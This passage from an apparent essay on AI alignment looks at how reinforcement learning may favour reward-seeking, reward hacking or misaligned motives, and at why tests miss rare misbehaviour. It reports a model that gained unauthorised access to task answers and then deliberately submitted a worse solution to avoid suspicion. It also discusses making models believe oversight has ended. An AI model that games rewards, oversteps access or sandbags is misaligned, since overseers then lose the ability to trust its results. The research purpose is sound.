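The last factor is the skill gap. If a model reasons about the grader in 1% of attempts and doing so raises its success rate from 40% to 60%, the push is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2 ≈ 0.002. At 10% of attempts, the push would be 0.018.

A small push toward reward-seeking may not spread it before the skill gap closes, because the model is also getting better at doing the task directly, and nearly all its practice is of that kind. The outcome therefore also depends on how quickly each approach improves with practice, which the post calls its learnability.

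Training on many kinds of task changes the race because habits carry over from one task to another. Suppose there are 101 tasks and each passes on a tenth of its push to the others. The total push on a habit that appears in 1% of attempts is then

0.002 × (1 + 100 × 0.1) = 0.022

which is more than a habit ten times as common would get from one task. In the post's simulations, too, a rarer starting habit can still win if training is varied enough, and the number of tasks needed follows a nearly straight line when both axes are logarithmic. This holds only if reasoning about the grader helps on average and carries over at least as well as direct skill does.

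The post warns readers not to take the details seriously. For instance, it assumes, probably falsely, that getting better at a task directly doesn't help when the model is also thinking about the grader. A commenter objected that arithmetic also carries over between tasks, though it has nothing to do with reward-seeking. This matters because wanting to do what the developer intends is as general a habit as wanting to please the grader, so variety in the tasks alone favours both over narrow tricks. But a skill gap could favour the reward-seeker, and that gap exists when the grader rewards something other than what the developer intended.

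A more developed theory appeared on 3 December 2026 in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it against real reinforcement learning runs. They predict that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The condition about compute makes sense because adding environments then leaves each with a smaller share of the training, so a trick that works in only one has less time to develop, while a general strategy gets practice in all of them.

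Defenders of the breeding reply recommend varied training because it separates the intended goal from its rivals, as it does in the coin and red-door cases. But the same variety may encourage the rival goal of pleasing the grader. The outcome then depends heavily on how often graders reward the wrong thing, which developers can reduce but probably not to zero.

### What the model already tends to do

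Neither theory explains which of two equally good habits will win. Geodesic, a group that studies the state of models just before heavy reinforcement learning, examined this with another simple mathematical model. A model chooses among several actions, and training changes the parameter behind each action in proportion to

probability of the action × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose actions A and B both earn a reward of 1, anything else earns 0, and the model starts by choosing A 20% of the time and B 10%. The average reward is 0.3, so A and B each earn 0.7 more than average. Training pushes the model towards A by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and towards B by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. A gains on B because the model tries it more often, and the ratio between them keeps growing. Geodesic calls this "rich-get-richer" and proves that it always happens in the idealised case. In practice, training uses a limited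 sample of attempts, so a few lucky early tries can also put B ahead.

Breeding also depends on its starting stock, but in a different way. Suppose that 20 foxes in 100 approach people because they like company, another 10 because they care about people, and both motives are heritable. If a breeder keeps only these 30, the next generation will still have the two motives in a ratio of about 2 to 1. Later rounds will change the ratio only by chance, because both motives lead to the same score. In Geodesic's model, by contrast, reinforcement learning makes a motive with a small lead dominant. In both processes, a trait that is wholly absent stays absent until something else introduces it.

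Geodesic also considered unequal rewards. In its example, honest attempts succeed 80% of the time and earn 0.8 on average, while a hack always earns 1. A model that starts out mostly honest will first learn to do the task honestly. Once it makes honest attempts 99% of the time and hacks 1% of the time, the average reward is 0.802. Honest attempts now earn slightly less than average, so training begins to discourage them. Starting out mostly honest therefore only delays the hack, which takes over if training continues for long enough.

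The last case that Geodesic describes is closest to inner alignment. Two patterns of thought, one aligned and one misaligned, succeed equally often in training but lead to different actions elsewhere. Whichever pattern is more common at the start comes to dominate. The developer sees the same rising scores either way, because nothing in the training tasks distinguishes the two patterns. Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in language models they had prepared with mixed dispositions. Geodesic says that its equations don't prove how language models learn, and the exact effect depends on how the equations represent the model's choices.

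If the effect occurs in practice, developers should shape a model's character before reinforcement learning makes it much more capable. They can write new examples of the behaviour they want and train on those first, which gives them an advantage over the fox breeders, who had to work with whatever animals the fur farms supplied.

### Situations that no test reproduces

All these experiments cover only situations that researchers were able to set up. Even in those situations, a model that passes every test may still misbehave occasionally. A model that misbehaves in 0.1% of such cases would pass 300 tests in a row 74% of the time, because 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74. If people used it a million times a day in similar situations, it would misbehave about 1,000 times a day.

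More tests would reduce that uncertainty, but only for cases like the ones tested. No company can give a model real control of an army or a power grid to see what it does, and a model may recognise a staged version. Højmark and colleagues cite a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

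Training on invented documents may get round part of this difficulty. Højmark and colleagues used it to get models to act on quite implausible beliefs, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a certain style of loop. They suggest that researchers could use the method to study other dispositions that models hide or alter when they notice a test. People who doubt that anyone can test an AI's loyalty argue that it wouldn't believe it had the chance to take over, so somebody could try using the method to make a model believe that human oversight has ended.

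However, the documents can change the behavior they are meant to measure. Both sets of documents reduced broken promises in the earlier version of o3 well below the original rate, probably because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent. A model that falsely believes it has escaped oversight is also no more capable than before, so it may miss options that a stronger model in the same position would see immediately.

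Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says that evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". It reports that the organisation now puts evaluations second to studying how dispositions change as models become more aware of their situation and train on longer tasks. The comparison of earlier and later versions of o3 is work of this type. Researchers can use the direction of change it shows to make a forecast, then check that forecast when the next model arrives.
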